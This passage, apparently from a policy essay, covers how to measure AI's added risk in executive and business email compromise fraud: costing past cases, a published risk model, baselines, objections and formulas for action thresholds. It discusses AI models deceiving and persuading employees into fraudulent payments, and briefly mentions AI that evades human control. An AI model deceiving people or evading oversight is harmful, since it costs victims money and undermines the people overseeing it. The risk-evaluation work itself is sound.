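| Obtain bank accounts | €10,000 | 10% | €1,000 |
| Move and withdraw the money | €15,000 | 0% | €0 |
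| Total | €30,000 | | €4,300 |

In this example, AI cuts the cost by 14%. Even if it did all the research and persuasion for free, the saving would be only 20%, because laundering is the bottleneck. A manipulation test would measure the second row, and could show a large improvement there that hardly changed the gang's budget.

This method has two weaknesses for fraud. It treats AI as a way to do the same job for less money, so it misses any increase in the share of employees who comply. It also relies on famous cases, which are successes, so it leaves out what a gang spends on failed attempts. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the gang pays to research and contact 100 companies for each success, which would make those early phases far more important than the table suggests. Costing past cases therefore works best alongside an experiment that measures the success rate.

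### A published model that includes business email compromise

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models structured much like the loss chain. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. One model covers amateur criminals who use social engineering and BEC against organisations with money or valuable data.

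The team first estimated each factor assuming AI gave attackers no significant help, mostly using data two or three years old. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI completed harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The factors behind the increase varied, and neither more attempts nor better ones explained it in every scenario.

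The structure is more useful for fraud than the current numbers. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive anyone, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, a language model played five different experts, and one human reviewed the results. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

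Results from an experiment on employees could replace the weakest of these estimates. The model would then rely on expert judgement mainly for the number of gangs and attempts, where official statistics are of little use.

### Objections to using existing fraud as the baseline

**A high baseline can make serious harm look small.** If human callers persuade 40% of employees to comply with a request and AI persuades 48%, the uplift ratio is only 1.2. But a one-fifth increase in losses from American BEC would cost about $609 million a year. Evaluators should therefore report the difference in percentage points and the implied loss alongside the ratio. They should also choose a request that most people refuse, so that AI has room to do better than human callers.

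One can also object on moral grounds that existing fraud is a crime governments are trying to reduce, so matching it is hardly a sign of safety. That is a good reason not to treat a ratio of one as approval, but the evaluation still needs a baseline, because without one nobody can tell which losses a safer AI model would have prevented.

**The baseline moves as criminals adopt AI.** In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that developers who compare each new model with earlier AI may gradually accept intolerable risks. If five successive models each raise compliance by 15% over the previous one, each increase looks modest, but compliance doubles overall.

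A permanent comparison with humans who don't use AI would reveal the doubling by measuring how much AI has added in total. Researchers would have to test new human callers each time, using the same instructions, because employees and payment controls change. This comparison will become more artificial as working fraudsters rely on AI, so researchers also need a comparison with current criminal practice to measure what a new model would add now.

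**Averages hide rare large losses.** Suppose gangs make 10,000 attempts and obtain 80 payments of €50,000, or €4 million. AI then enables one more fraud, worth €25 million. The number of successes rises by about 1%, while losses rise more than sevenfold. No realistic compliance experiment would detect the extra case. Even if none of 685 employees made a very large payment, the true rate of such payments could be as high as about 0.4%.

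Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the amount requested and testing senior finance staff as a separate group. They can also examine each of the largest known frauds to identify which controls AI could have defeated. These analyses would still miss methods that nobody has tried. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges the same limit in its framework, which covers only known risks.

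**Fraud may not represent other kinds of manipulation.** A fraudulent payment is a single act with a clear victim and a recorded amount, and a bank can sometimes reverse it. None of that is true of radicalising someone or gradually convincing a voter of something false. A model could be poor at imitating a chief executive but very good at encouraging an unhealthy attachment over several months.

This objection is correct, and it limits what a fraud test can show. Such a test should supplement political and health experiments, not replace them, but it could also help interpret their results. If the models that change the most opinions also obtain the most payments, opinion tests are a reasonable early warning for fraud. If the rankings differ, developers need separate tests. Either conclusion would require results from many models, since the rankings of five or six could match by chance.

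### Setting a threshold

Some developers have already set limits based on cost. Jackson and colleagues report that Meta's framework describes AI that could run a long scam from first contact to moving the money "for significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". This is a comparison with existing crime, but it doesn't put a number on "significantly". The AI company Magic set a more precise limit for hacking, a tenfold reduction in cost. OpenAI once proposed a limit for models that more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later removed it.

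Other limits are too high for ordinary fraud. xAI counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, but only if it comes from weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. It has set these levels for weapons and for risks from AI that evades human control, but not for manipulation. Executive fraud would fit this lower tier better than the critical one.

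A limit for fraud could start from the additional loss that would justify action, then work backwards:

**uplift that triggers action = 1 + additional loss ÷ (baseline loss × share of attempts using the model)**

Suppose a regulator decides that an extra $300 million a year in American BEC losses requires a response. Losses would reach that level at an uplift of about 2 if criminals used the model in 10% of attempts, or about 1.2 if they used it in half. The fivefold effect in Vaccaro and colleagues' example would add about $1.2 billion even at 10% use. A limit suited to rare biological attacks is therefore too lax for a crime as common as BEC.

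The developer has to forecast the share of attempts, because nobody can observe it before release. The forecast should be higher for a cheap model without strong safeguards than for one that refuses to impersonate people. The developer should then compare the trigger with the upper end of the experiment's confidence interval for uplift. In the earlier example, where 13% of employees paid the AI and 10% paid the skilled human, the best estimate of uplift is 1.3. That is below a trigger of 1.5, but the confidence interval extends above 1.5, so the developer would need to run a larger study or strengthen the safeguards.

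Compliance should not be the only trigger for a review. A tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt should prompt one even if the AI persuades no more people than a human does. Evidence that a cloned voice makes employees skip call-backs should also prompt a review, because those calls protect companies against the largest losses.

Jackson and colleagues recommend expressing limits as probabilities, such as the chance that a model adds more than a given amount of loss, and updating them as evidence arrives. They propose doing this with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors so that new data on one changes the estimates for the others. Their case study is AI-assisted phishing. They warn that security companies, whose reports are a major source of baseline data, may exaggerate threats to increase demand.

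The calculation can't determine how much additional fraud is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide this, partly because the people who bear the risk are rarely those who control the technology. The marginal risk framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model. A voice tool that adds $300 million in fraud may also restore speech to people who have lost it. Crossing the limit could therefore lead first to a requirement that the tool verify a speaker's consent before cloning a voice, and to a ban only if such safeguards fail.
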